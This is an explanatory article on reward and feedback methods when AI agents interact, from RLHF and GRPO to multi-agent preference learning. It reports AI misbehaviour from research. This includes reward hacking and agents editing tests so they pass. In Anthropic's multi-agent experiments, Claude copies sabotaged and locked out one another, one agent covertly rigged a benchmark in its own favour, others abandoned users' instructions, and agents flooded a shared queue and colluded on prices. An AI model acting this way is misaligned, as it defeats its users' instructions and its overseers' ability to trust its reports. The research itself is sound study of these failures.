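# Feedback and reward signals when AI agents train and work with other AI agents

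## How models learn from human preferences, and the tools for describing several agents

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps, using tools or messages, to complete a task. Feedback is any information about how well the agent did, and reward is the number that its training tries to increase. For the chat assistants of 2022 and 2023, both came indirectly from people. Someone read two answers and marked the better one, and developers trained the model towards answers of that kind. Agents now also deal with one another. For example, one agent writes code and a second reviews it, or a purchasing agent negotiates with another company's sales agent. The share of AI activity that involves such exchanges is not known, and it may differ a good deal between training and deployment. Wherever they happen, human preferences are harder to use as a source of reward, because often no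 person reads the exchange, several agents may have produced the one result, and the other party can change its behaviour in response.

Researchers have proposed substitutes ranging from AI judges to prices and penalties between agents. Most build on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure used to train early AI assistants, or on the part of game theory that describes several learners at once.

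### From comparisons to a reward

After its first training on text, a language model only predicts the next word. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons on model training, gives an example in which such a model responds to a quiz question with another question, about the capital of Italy, because quiz questions in its training text are usually followed by more quiz questions. Developers first address this by training the model to imitate sample answers. But a sample shows one good answer without showing what makes another one worse, and nobody can write a formula for "good". Comparisons help because people who could not define a good summary can usually pick the better of two. In *Preference Data*, Lambert treats such choices as a "proxy signal" for the reward that developers cannot write down.

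The once-standard method for training language models on human preferences comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes its three steps, which relied on 40 hired contractors. First, the contractors wrote sample answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. Second, the contractors ranked the model's own answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Third, the language model answered 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model's weights to raise the scores. The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way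 to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger.

Two features of this recipe matter for agents. First, people's judgments enter only in the first two steps, so nobody read most of the answers that the final step rewarded. Training without a human reader is therefore not new, since RLHF always relied on the reward model's scores, learned from answers that people had compared, being accurate for answers that nobody had seen. Second, Ouyang and colleagues said that they had fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and themselves, and did not claim to have captured human values at large.

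The reward model needs some way to turn "A is better than B" into numbers. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It gives each answer a score r and ties the scores to choices like this:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, the formula gives 50%. If A scores one point higher, it gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%, and if A scores two points higher, it gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 4 and 3 give the same probability as scores of 104 and 103. For each labeled pair, the reward model's penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the model scored the chosen answer one point above the other, and 1.31 if it scored it one point below. Developers fit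 the model by adjusting its weights to reduce this penalty across the labeled pairs.

*Beyond RLHF* (2025), a theoretical paper on the method, acknowledges that the formula cannot represent cyclic preferences. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can match those preferences. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* adds that preferences drift during labeling, depend on how the question is framed, and have many dimensions, which the method reduces to one number. These simplifications are mostly tolerable for single answers to single questions, and reward models have worked well enough in practice. Strategies are a harder case because cycles are common among them. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, paper beats rock, scissors beats paper, and rock beats scissors.

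### Training against the reward

With a reward model in hand, developers train the policy, which is the rule that turns what an agent sees into what it does. In a language model the weights embody that rule. The training objective has two parts:

maximize: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer that the policy π gives to it, and π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new model's answer probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those that people compared. For very different answers, a high score may reflect an error in the reward model, and an optimizer without the penalty will find such errors.

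Nathan Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, derives the exact solution of this objective, which shows how strongly β affects the result. The best policy multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(r/β) and rescales so that the total is 1. If two answers were equally likely at the start and differ by one point of reward, the better-scoring one becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other with β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely with β = 0.1. As β goes to zero, the model always gives the top-scoring answer. *Beyond RLHF* counts this as a flaw in the objective itself, because a developer who gathers ever more data should be able to relax the penalty, but relaxing it fully yields a model that never varies its answers, and keeping it holds back the learning. The same solution underlies direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method from 2023 that trains the policy on the labeled pairs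 without a separate reward model.

RLHF proper usually relies on policy gradient methods. The model produces an answer and receives a score. The algorithm works out which small change to the weights would make that answer more likely, then takes a step in that direction if the score was good and in the opposite direction if it was bad. Raw scores are a poor way to judge this. If every answer to an easy prompt scores between 6 and 8, the algorithm pushes up the probability of all of them, and noise obscures the useful differences between them. So the algorithm subtracts a baseline, which is roughly the model's expected score on that prompt. The result, called the advantage, measures how much better or worse the answer did than the baseline.

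InstructGPT's algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), commonly gets its baseline from another large network that learns to predict scores. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, doesn't need this network. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, and every score is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The advantages are therefore +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training makes the first and last attempts more likely and the middle two less likely.

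The advantages depend on how many attempts in the group succeed. If only one attempt in four succeeds, its advantage rises to about +1.7 while the failures get about −0.6 each, so a rare success strongly affects training. If all four succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. This is why, according to the RLHF Book, many developers keep only tasks that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. GRPO in its usual form also gives every word of an attempt the same advantage, so an agent that took one clever step and ten useless ones on the way to success gets equal encouragement for all eleven.

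### Verifiable rewards, and what preferences still do in 2026

A verifiable reward is computed by a check, which may compare a final answer with a known one, run a test suite or apply the rules of a game. Scores of exactly 1 and 0 usually come from such checks rather than from a reward model, which predicts what a person would have liked. For a program that should return Fibonacci numbers, the tests might check that the zeroth, first and tenth are 0, 1 and 55; if all pass, the reward is 1. The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" dates from late 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 model made the method famous in January 2025.

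Papers from before 2025 tend to present preference training as the natural last step in making a language model. By 2026 the balance had shifted. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls verifiable rewards the dominant approach for reasoning models and agents. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the simplest reason for leaving RLHF out of a training run: every prompt in the run allowed an unambiguous check by program, so a reward model could only have added noise. Many teams that train on checks also drop the penalty for drifting from the starting model, since a test suite is harder to fool than a learned imitation of taste. (Harder, not impossible; an agent that can edit the tests has an easy way to pass them.)

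Developers still use preference training for qualities that can't be checked automatically, but they disagree about how to combine it with training on checkable tasks. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe an eight-stage recipe from Amazon that starts with imitation, moves through reasoning, coding, instruction following and three kinds of agent work, and ends with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They put RLHF last because of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score should measure. The easier a reward is to hack, the less time they want the model to spend training on it. The RLHF stage raised the model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended answers, from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. Two of three search benchmarks hardly changed, and the third fell from 54.0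 to 51.4. Preference training therefore added gains in open-ended answers that the seven earlier stages had not produced. Yet no stage of the recipe, including RLHF, used new human annotation. By 2026, the "human feedback" in RLHF can mean public data and a model that judges answers. When an AI model supplies the preference judgments itself, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

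Other recipes mix the signals instead of using them one after another. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a single stage that covers software engineering, search, mathematics, safety and chat, using a variant of GRPO with 16 attempts per prompt. *GLM-5* (2026) combines fixed rules with two kinds of reward model in its general training stage, and adds answers by human experts to keep the style from becoming mechanical.

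A weighted sum of correctness and preference can rank a wrong solution above a correct one. Suppose a correct but clumsy solution earns 1 for correctness and 0.1 for preference, while a polished wrong one earns 0 and 0.9. If preference has a weight of 2, the wrong solution wins by 1.8 to 1.2. Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026), in *G3PO*, prevent this by ranking attempts on correctness first and using the preference score only to break ties. They report consistent gains over standard baselines. The method needs a reliable way to check correctness, which exists for mathematics problems but usually not for a negotiation between two agents.

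### One learner, then several

In the standard RLHF set-up, the model answers a prompt from a fixed dataset, the reward model scores the answer, and the episode ends without affecting the next prompt. When an agent works, each command it runs changes what it sees next. Such work is usually described as a Markov decision process, which includes states and the actions available in them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) sets out the other two parts: a transition rule P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward r(s, a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. The agent looks for the policy that earns the most reward over the whole run, often with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

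The RLHF Book illustrates reinforcement learning with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. The thermostat learns a sensible rule by trial and error, and the rule keeps working because the physics of the room doesn't change.

If a second learning agent controls the window and is rewarded for fresh air, the thermostat's problem becomes part of a Markov game. Each agent has its own actions and reward, and the transition rule P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) depends on both agents' actions. The rewards r₁ and r₂ may also depend on both actions. If the designer makes the two rewards identical, the agents share a team reward. If the rewards partly agree and partly conflict, the interaction is mixed-motive.

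Suppose that switching on the heater in a cold room brings it up to temperature within ten minutes 90% of the time if the window is shut, and 20% of the time if it is open. Early in training, the second agent opens the window in one cold spell out of ten, so the heater works in 83% of cases. Later, the second agent opens it in eight out of ten, and the heater works in only 34%. The room, the heater and the thermostat's rule are the same as before, but the outcome of the thermostat's action now depends on what the second agent has learned. If the second agent's policy were frozen, the thermostat could treat the window as part of its environment, and the game would reduce to a Markov decision process. The second agent therefore makes the problem a new one only if it keeps adapting.

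A game with a single round is enough to show what happens when each agent's training follows its own reward. In the prisoner's dilemma two agents choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. They might share a computing service that slows down under load, where cooperating means keeping to a fair share and defecting means flooding the service with requests. In each cell A's payoff comes first:

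| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets a higher reward by defecting. It gets 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by cooperating. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, a set of policies, one for each agent, from which no agent can raise its own reward by changing its policy alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of the single round, since either agent could raise its reward from 3 to 5 by defecting. Self-interested learning can settle at an equilibrium even if the outcome is poor, and here the equilibrium has the lowest total payoff in the table.

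Training both agents on advantages leads to mutual defection. If B cooperates with probability p, A earns 5p + (1 − p) on average by defecting and 3p by cooperating. The difference is 1 + p, which is positive for every p. A's attempts that defect will therefore have positive advantages on average, and a policy gradient method will make defection more likely. Training B in the same way has the same effect. The algorithm is working correctly throughout, because each agent's reward favours each step towards defection.

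Cooperation can become an equilibrium when the game is repeated and the agents can remember earlier rounds. Suppose both follow the rule "cooperate until the other defects, then defect for good". Following the rule yields 3 in every round, for a discounted total of 3 / (1 − γ). Breaking it yields 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + γ / (1 − γ). Cooperation yields at least as much when γ is one half or more, so it is an equilibrium among sufficiently patient agents. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, so the payoffs alone do not determine which of the two a pair of learners will reach.

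### Feedback that changes the weights and feedback that does not

An agent can remember that a partner defected last time without any training, by keeping the fact in a file or in its conversation history and reading it before the next round. People call both this information and the reward in training "feedback", but the two work differently.

Training feedback changes the model's weights. It requires many examples and access to the model, and its effects apply wherever the model is used, including on tasks unrelated to the one that supplied the reward. Deployment feedback, as meant here, enters only the agent's memory. For example, a purchasing agent might note that a supplier's agent has twice promised a delivery date and missed it, then choose another supplier for the next order. Its policy, the rule that maps what it sees to what it does, is unchanged, but what it sees now includes the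 note. One note can be enough to change the choice, but a copy of the agent without the note will go on trusting the supplier, and deleting the note removes its effect. A company that rents its model from a developer may be unable to change the weights, but it can nearly always edit the notes.

Records of one model's use can also become training data for the next. Most of the prompts used to train InstructGPT came from customers trying earlier versions of the model on a public test page. People wrote those prompts, and paid contractors ranked the answers. If a developer trains on logs of agents dealing with other agents, the training data will include messages that the other agents wrote, and those agents may have interests of their own.

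## What fails when the other party is an agent that adapts

The contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT compared finished texts from one model, and nothing the model wrote changed the next prompt. This method relies on four assumptions: the judge is not part of the interaction, one policy produced the output, the environment does not respond to the policy, and judging each output separately captures what matters about the whole. Developers of chat assistants seldom have to think about these assumptions because they hold well enough. When agents work with each other, all four weaken, some much more than others.

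### Testing the four assumptions

Agents that judge one another often have something to gain from the verdict. A seller's agent that rates a negotiation, for example, has a reason to give high marks to a buyer who paid too much. Developers can usually solve this by bringing in a third party that has nothing to gain. In one experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws and reviewed one another's findings. A separate arbiter agent, which could make mistakes but had no findings of its own to defend, decided which findings were valid and new.

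The assumption of a single author is harder to defend. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a financial report that no single agent could produce. An orchestrator sends one agent to find news and company filings, another to extract the figures, and another to analyse the trends, then writes the summary itself. Suppose a reader prefers one such report to another because its revenue figure is right. The agent that read the filings deserves the credit, but the label covers the whole report, so training on it would reinforce all four agents equally. If the four are copies of one model, the harm is smaller, because a single policy produced the text, though in four different contexts. If they come from four companies, none of them can tell from the label what to change.

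Like the thermostat's rule in the earlier window example, a reward model can fail when its environment responds. Developers fit the model to past interactions, and it keeps giving the same scores after the other agents have changed their behaviour.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how judging each agent's output separately goes wrong. In the earlier example, two agents that share a computing service earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. Suppose a judge compares two possible replies by agent A, with B's reply held fixed, and prefers the one that serves A's user better. If the reward model's scores equal A's payoffs, defection scores two points higher when B cooperates and one point higher when B defects, so under the Bradley-Terry formula the judge usually picks defection in either case. Training on these labels pushes A towards defection, and training B the same way does the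 same to B. The trained agents then earn 1 each instead of 3, even though each gives the reply its judge would prefer.

More labels would not help, because every label compares two replies by one agent. The data therefore never includes the comparison that would reveal the problem, between both users getting 3 and both getting 1. The result also depends on what the judge values. A judge who added up both users' payoffs would prefer A to cooperate whether B cooperates (6 to 5) or defects (5 to 2). People often care about the other side, so human raters might also prefer cooperation, but only if they can see how the reply affects the other user.

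### When a policy changes its own environment

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) makes the most developed argument about environments that respond to the model. It calls mainstream AI development solipsistic because it treats the world outside the model as a fixed source of data and scores. Developers pretrain on existing text, train against a frozen reward model and measure progress on fixed tests, none of which changes in response as the model improves. Other agents, if they appear at all, are treated as a part of the environment that the model can predict but that doesn't respond to it.

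The paper opens with a hypothetical evening in 2027. Three competing reservation systems in San Francisco learn to make phantom bookings so their users always have a table. Restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms respond to the false demand. Every system meets its own objective, but fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people cannot get dinner.

Three definitions turn the story into a theory. Endogenous non-stationarity means that deploying a policy π changes the transition rule or the rewards, because other parties respond to the policy. The rule P(s′ | s, a) becomes a rule that depends on π. "Endogenous" separates this from changes with an outside cause, such as the seasons. The train-test-deploy gap is the resulting loss of performance:

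Gap(π) = J_train(π) − J_deploy(π)

J_train is the average total reward when everyone else behaves as they did in the historical data, and J_deploy is the average when they respond to π. Optimization is self-undermining if J_deploy falls when the weights move slightly in the direction that raises J_train fastest.

In an example with made-up numbers, a purchasing agent learns from old records that sellers' agents cut their price after a third refusal. Let θ be the share of negotiations in which the agent refuses three times. Against the sellers in the records, it saves 10θ dollars per order. Sellers in deployment notice the tactic and open with higher prices, which costs the buyer 8θ² dollars per order. The training score is 10θ, but the deployment result is 10θ − 8θ².

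| Share of negotiations with three refusals | Saving in training | Saving in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $5.00 | $3.00 |
| 0.625 | $6.25 | $3.13 |
| 1 | $10.00 | $2.00 |

Up to a share of 0.625, more refusals help on both measures. Beyond it, each step of training looks like progress and loses money.

Trivedi and colleagues prove that this will happen under four conditions, provided the others' response is strong enough. The other parties choose their best response to the policy, their responses vary smoothly with it, the policy exploits patterns that last only while the other parties stay the same, and their adaptation hurts the agent that caused it. The result depends mostly on the last condition, which holds in haggling and security but not when a supplier's agent learns which file format a buyer's agent can read, because that adaptation helps both. The result therefore helps identify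 where fixed rewards are dangerous, but it leaves open how much of agents' work meets the conditions. The paper has no experiments of its own, and its evidence comes mostly from older systems, such as pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices high and the automated trading in the Flash Crash of 2010.

Trivedi and colleagues argue against training an agent to predict how others will adapt, because large deployments create situations with no precedent in the data, a prediction changes the behaviour of anyone who knows about it, and the number of possible joint behaviours soon becomes too large to model. They add that even a perfect forecast would give the affected people no say in the outcome. These are good reasons to doubt that a prediction can be complete, but a partial one may still be useful. The paper proposes something close to partial prediction for evaluation, in which an agent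 is tested among counterparties that adapt to it, so that the test distribution depends on the agent's policy.

They also discuss the hope that competition will weed out uncooperative agents. Selection has favoured cooperation where partners meet repeatedly, can recognise each other and can punish bad behaviour. But an AI agent may be anonymous, or its owner may retrain it and redeploy it under another name.

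People adapt too. In *LLM Safety is a Multi-agent Problem*, a talk at ICLR 2026, Jaques argues that current safety training already goes wrong by treating the user as a static environment. If so, agents expose an old fault in preference training. They may expose it faster than people do, since a developer can update a model in days, while people and institutions take months or years to change their habits.

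### Changing preference training

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind would keep preference training as a basic requirement for every agent. But they expect that it "will likely require further adjustments" for dealings between agents, because earlier work aimed at general human values or a particular user's intent. They do not specify the adjustments, but they stress that the other party is no longer a trusted user and may be trying to manipulate the agent. Much of their proposal concerns the markets in which agents would trade.

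In *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*, Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy (2025) trained agents to interrupt a group's discussion when its members disagreed, without giving the answer, so that the group would slow down and re-examine its reasoning. Such an agent controls what it says but has much less control over how the others interpret it. The researchers model this as a modified-action Markov decision process, in which other agents may alter an action before it takes effect. They prove that DPO, which trains directly on labeled pairs, and its close relative IPO find the policy that would be best if every remark took effect unaltered.

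One task was a well-known logic puzzle. Four cards show D, A, 4 and 7, and the group must test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right answer is to turn over A and 7. Suppose the intervening agent recommends turning over an odd number, which is good advice, but doesn't say to leave the 4 alone. The group turns over A, 4 and 7 and gets the puzzle wrong.

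The intervening agents were versions of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, and copies of GPT-4o-mini played the group members. Each version took part in 50 ten-turn dialogues per condition. In the "resistant" condition, the researchers told the group members to acknowledge the interventions but not act on them. The frictional agent alignment framework (FAAF), an earlier method from the same laboratory, also learns from preference pairs, but its training objective compares the preferred and rejected interventions twice, once with a description of the group's disagreement and once without it. Partial credit in the table counts the cards that a group correctly included or left out.

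| Training method | Solved, ordinary group | Solved, resistant group | Partial credit, ordinary | Partial credit, resistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 35.5% | 28.3% | 80.6% | 70.2% |
| PPO | 40.9% | 38.2% | 76.7% | 76.3% |
| DPO | 41.8% | 42.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |
| IPO | 35.2% | 39.1% | 82.5% | 77.4% |
| FAAF | 48.5% | 52.6% | 85.1% | 84.4% |

FAAF did best in every column of the table. The loss that the theory predicts for DPO and IPO is less clear. When the group resisted, both methods earned less partial credit but solved slightly more puzzles outright. Nath and colleagues read the results as support for the theory, but the table clearly supports only FAAF's advantage.

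Their second task, in which a group works out the weights of coloured blocks, shows more clearly how standard preference training can affect a discussion. In the ordinary condition, the DPO agent helped its groups to agree, including on mistakes. Those groups ended with an average of 5.7 shared beliefs, against 5.1 for groups with the FAAF agent, but on average 16.6% of their shared beliefs were wrong at each turn, against 7.1%. With resistant groups, the error rates were almost the same (8.4% for DPO and 7.8% for FAAF), but the FAAF groups had more shared beliefs.

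All the participants were simulated, GPT-4o extracted the groups' beliefs and supplied the original preference labels, and the method that performed best was the researchers' own. Still, that method is a form of preference training, so the result supports recording more about the group in preference data rather than giving up such data.

### Claude models in groups

Anthropic's experiments, published in August 2026, used far stronger models and gave them longer tasks. They compared several Claude models, from the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 to the newer Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. These finished models differ in many ways, so the comparisons cannot isolate the effect of preference training. They do show how well models trained mainly to follow users' instructions cope with other agents.

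In the harshest test, researchers told three copies of one model to rewrite the same Python program, each in a different language. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 episodes per model, each up to four hours long. With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage one another's work while protecting their own. Each instruction was reasonable alone, but the agents could not carry out all three together, and no agent could tell this from its own instruction.

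The researchers sorted the endings into force, where one agent locked the others out; passivity, where all but one gave up; truce, where all agreed to a resolution; and no settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. In many of the successful cases, the agents apologised in writing, cleaned up the damage, explained the conflicting instructions and asked for a human to intervene.

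Some Mythos 5 agents settled their dispute with a tournament to find the fastest program. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be seen "metric shopping". The others accepted the contest, lost and conceded. The dispute ended peacefully, but the Rust agent had helped choose the test, and the losing agents had dropped their users' instructions without consulting those users.

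Anthropic also had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. The agents proposed changes to the shared code as pull requests, which take effect only when someone merges them. The share of merged requests fell as groups grew, most steeply for the two oldest models. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 requests and Opus 4.6 agents 980, and few were ever closed. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but largely by staying out of one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared code and merged most of its requests. A reward for merged requests would have scored isolation and teamwork about equally. (All the games were bad. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.)

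Copies of a model also tend to make the same choice at the same time. In one early run, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code exactly the same name. When agents had to share a job queue with limited capacity, they flooded it with automatic requests. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and had 117 jobs accepted. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where the agents could talk, they all settled on the same strategy and defected together, which sharply reduced their rewards. Identical agents should find this game easy, because if they always choose alike, they can only get 3 each by cooperating or 1 each by defecting. In a separate pricing game, similar behaviour led to collusion.

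A rater who examined one agent at a time would miss this kind of failure, because one agent that checks a queue 30 times a second is a nuisance, but dozens doing it make the queue useless. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to be less uniform, because they will have different histories and come from different companies.

Two further experiments concern trust. In the first, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted informants. One informant lied at a fixed rate, and the agent had no warning that anyone might lie. The reports overlapped, so an attentive agent could identify the liar from contradictions. At higher lying rates, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. In the second, groups of four had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that everyone knew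 favoured the wrong option, and each deciding fact was known to only one member. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes. Groups of the other models were right 17% to 36% of the time, worse than chance, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

The two tests require opposite corrections. An agent that learns to distrust whatever contradicts the majority will be harder to fool in the first test but more likely to ignore the decisive fact in the second. Rewarding scepticism or agreement in general would therefore improve one result and worsen the other. The agent needs to learn whom to believe and when, and a preference label on a single message provides little information about that.

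### Do norms learned from people carry over?

There is a reasonable case that habits learned from people carry over to dealings with other agents. Models learn from a large record of people negotiating, apologising and sharing work, and human raters generally prefer honest and considerate answers. An agent that has learned not to destroy a colleague's files has some reason to spare another agent's files too. The written apologies in the truce episodes look like an example of this. Mythos 5 did very well in the conflict and both trust tests, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that it needed a special reward for dealing with agents.

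Some joint work may not need much cooperation. In the search for security flaws, the 45 Mythos Preview agents working as a group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the 266 were in code that the separate agents had not been told to search. In the code that both searched, they used a similar number of tokens per flaw, and only 12 flaws turned up in both searches. The agents in the group had built themselves tools and specialised, but when one missed a flaw, the others' work did not suffer.

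Anthropic nonetheless concludes that cooperation does not follow from capability. The company points out that its Mythos models often locked the other agents out before making peace, and that a more capable agent can take forceful action sooner. The game project offers some support, since Sonnet 5 shared code better than Mythos Preview, which belongs to a more capable line of models. Yet the newest Mythos model was also the best at reaching a truce, and results in the trust experiments generally improved with newer or more capable models. The evidence shows that more capable agents don't always cooperate better, but capability and cooperation did rise together on several of these tests.

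The conflict and hidden-fact experiments also used copies of a single model. A 98% truce rate among three copies of Mythos 5 is weak evidence of how one would fare against an agent from another company with other habits. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) illustrates the worry with a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and ten carry on and bring home the catch. The ninety captains have good values, and they have just learned that acting on them meant losing the catch. This is only an illustration, but it identifies a problem that better training of each captain would not fix.

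### How much interaction is between agents?

Nobody appears to have measured what share of AI activity consists of agents dealing with agents. The available figures measure related things and are easy to misread.

Web traffic is the most common example. Fortune (2026) reported in July that bots now account for most web traffic, and that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms had grown by 7,851% in a year, according to the security company HUMAN. That growth started from almost nothing. In *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*, Packer (2026) used a bot-detection service to count 9.8 million visitors over 30 days. Bots made up 44% of them, but AI agents browsing on a person's behalf made up only 0.2%. These agents also mostly interact with websites, not other agents.

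Workplace figures have a similar gap. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* analysed more than seven million minutes of activity in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Several agents were running at once in 6.1% of that time, and 84% of users never ran more than two. The data could not show whether parallel agents worked together, or whether one agent had started others within its own session, which is probably where much of the contact between agents happens. SiliconANGLE's *Databricks reports finds surge in AI agent adoption despite governance bottlenecks* (2026) reports that the use of multi-agent workflows among over 20,000 customers of the software company Databricks grew by 327% in four months, but only 19% of organisations had deployed agents at scale.

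Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is the clearest case of large-scale contact between agents. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) covers about 2.4 million posts and 3.2 million comments that 174,458 agents wrote there from January to March 2026. Much of this activity involves little real interaction. *Interaction Theater* (2026), which analyzed comments by several thousand agents on the site, found that 65% of the comments shared no distinguishing vocabulary with the post they appeared under, and only 5% belonged to a threaded conversation.

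These figures all describe deployment. There is even less data on training, where a developer can run any number of agents against each other in private. Anthropic forecasts that interactions between agents "could plausibly exceed" those that involve people, but in the same article it describes true multiagent systems as still in their infancy.

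## Human preferences over what a group of agents does together

In the prisoner's dilemma, labelers who judged one agent's replies never compared mutual cooperation with mutual defection. The most direct fix is to show people whole episodes, including every agent's actions, and ask which went better.

### Comparing joint episodes

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the theory of this extension, at first under the title *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They keep the Bradley-Terry model but score an episode τ instead of an answer, and they assume a separate label for each agent i:

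P(τ preferred to τ′ for agent i) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(Rᵢ(τ) − Rᵢ(τ′))))

Rᵢ(τ) = sum over all steps h of rᵢ(sₕ, aₕ)

Here sₕ is the state at step h, and aₕ lists every agent's action at that step, so agent A's reward can depend on agent B's actions. A developer who wants one score for the group can sum the Rᵢ over the agents.

The choice between separate labels and a sum matters a great deal. Suppose each episode is one round of the prisoner's dilemma, and the scores equal the payoffs given earlier (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a lone defector while the other agent gets 0). The table gives the probability that a label favours the episode in which both cooperate.

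| Both cooperate, compared with | Label for A | Label for B | Label for the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both defect | 88% | 88% | 98% |
| Only A defects | 12% | 95% | 73% |

The data now include the comparison between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, which was missing before, and all three labels are correct on it. But A's own label still favours defecting alone. If the developer keeps the labels separate and looks for an equilibrium, the result is again mutual defection, even with perfectly accurate data. If the developer adds up the scores instead, cooperation is the best outcome. Adding them up is natural for a team that works for one company, but much less so for agents that work for different people.

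### Which episodes the data must contain

Zhang and colleagues want to find an equilibrium from a fixed set of labeled episodes. They measure success by the Nash gap, which is the sum of the most each agent could gain if only that agent changed its policy. In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection has a gap of 0, and mutual cooperation has a gap of 4 because each agent could gain 2 by defecting.

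Zhang and colleagues prove that when several agents are trained, data that cover only the best policies are not enough. Whether a set of policies is an equilibrium depends on what would happen if one agent deviated, so the data must also include episodes in which one agent deviates while the others do not. With a single agent, the data only need to cover the best policy well, because a cautious algorithm can treat everything missing from the data as bad and stay with what worked.

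Their proof uses a pair of two-by-two games, which can be read as a negotiation. A seller's agent and a buyer's agent divide a surplus of 1, and each can bluff or be frank. Bluffing works in one game and backfires in the other.

| Seller's agent | Buyer's agent | Seller's share if bluffs work | Seller's share if bluffs backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluffs | Bluffs | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Frank | Frank | 0.5 | 0.5 |
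| Bluffs | Frank | 1 | 0 |
| Frank | Bluffs | 0 | 1 |

In equilibrium, both agents bluff if bluffs work in their market and are frank if bluffs backfire. Suppose the data contain only episodes in which the two agents behave alike. Every comparison is then between two even splits, so the labels are random, with even odds in both markets, and collecting more of them doesn't help tell the markets apart. The data include the equilibrium in either case, but they don't show which behavior it is. For any pair of policies, the Nash gaps in the two markets add up to exactly 1, so any guess has a gap of at least 0.5 in one of them.

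A single episode with one bluffer and one frank agent would largely settle the question. In general, the data needs to cover only an equilibrium and every one-agent deviation from it. For four agents with ten strategies each, that is 37 of the 10,000 possible combinations. However, a developer has to know the equilibrium to identify these deviations, and finding the equilibrium was the reason for collecting the data. In practice, developers collect varied episodes and hope that the necessary ones are among them.

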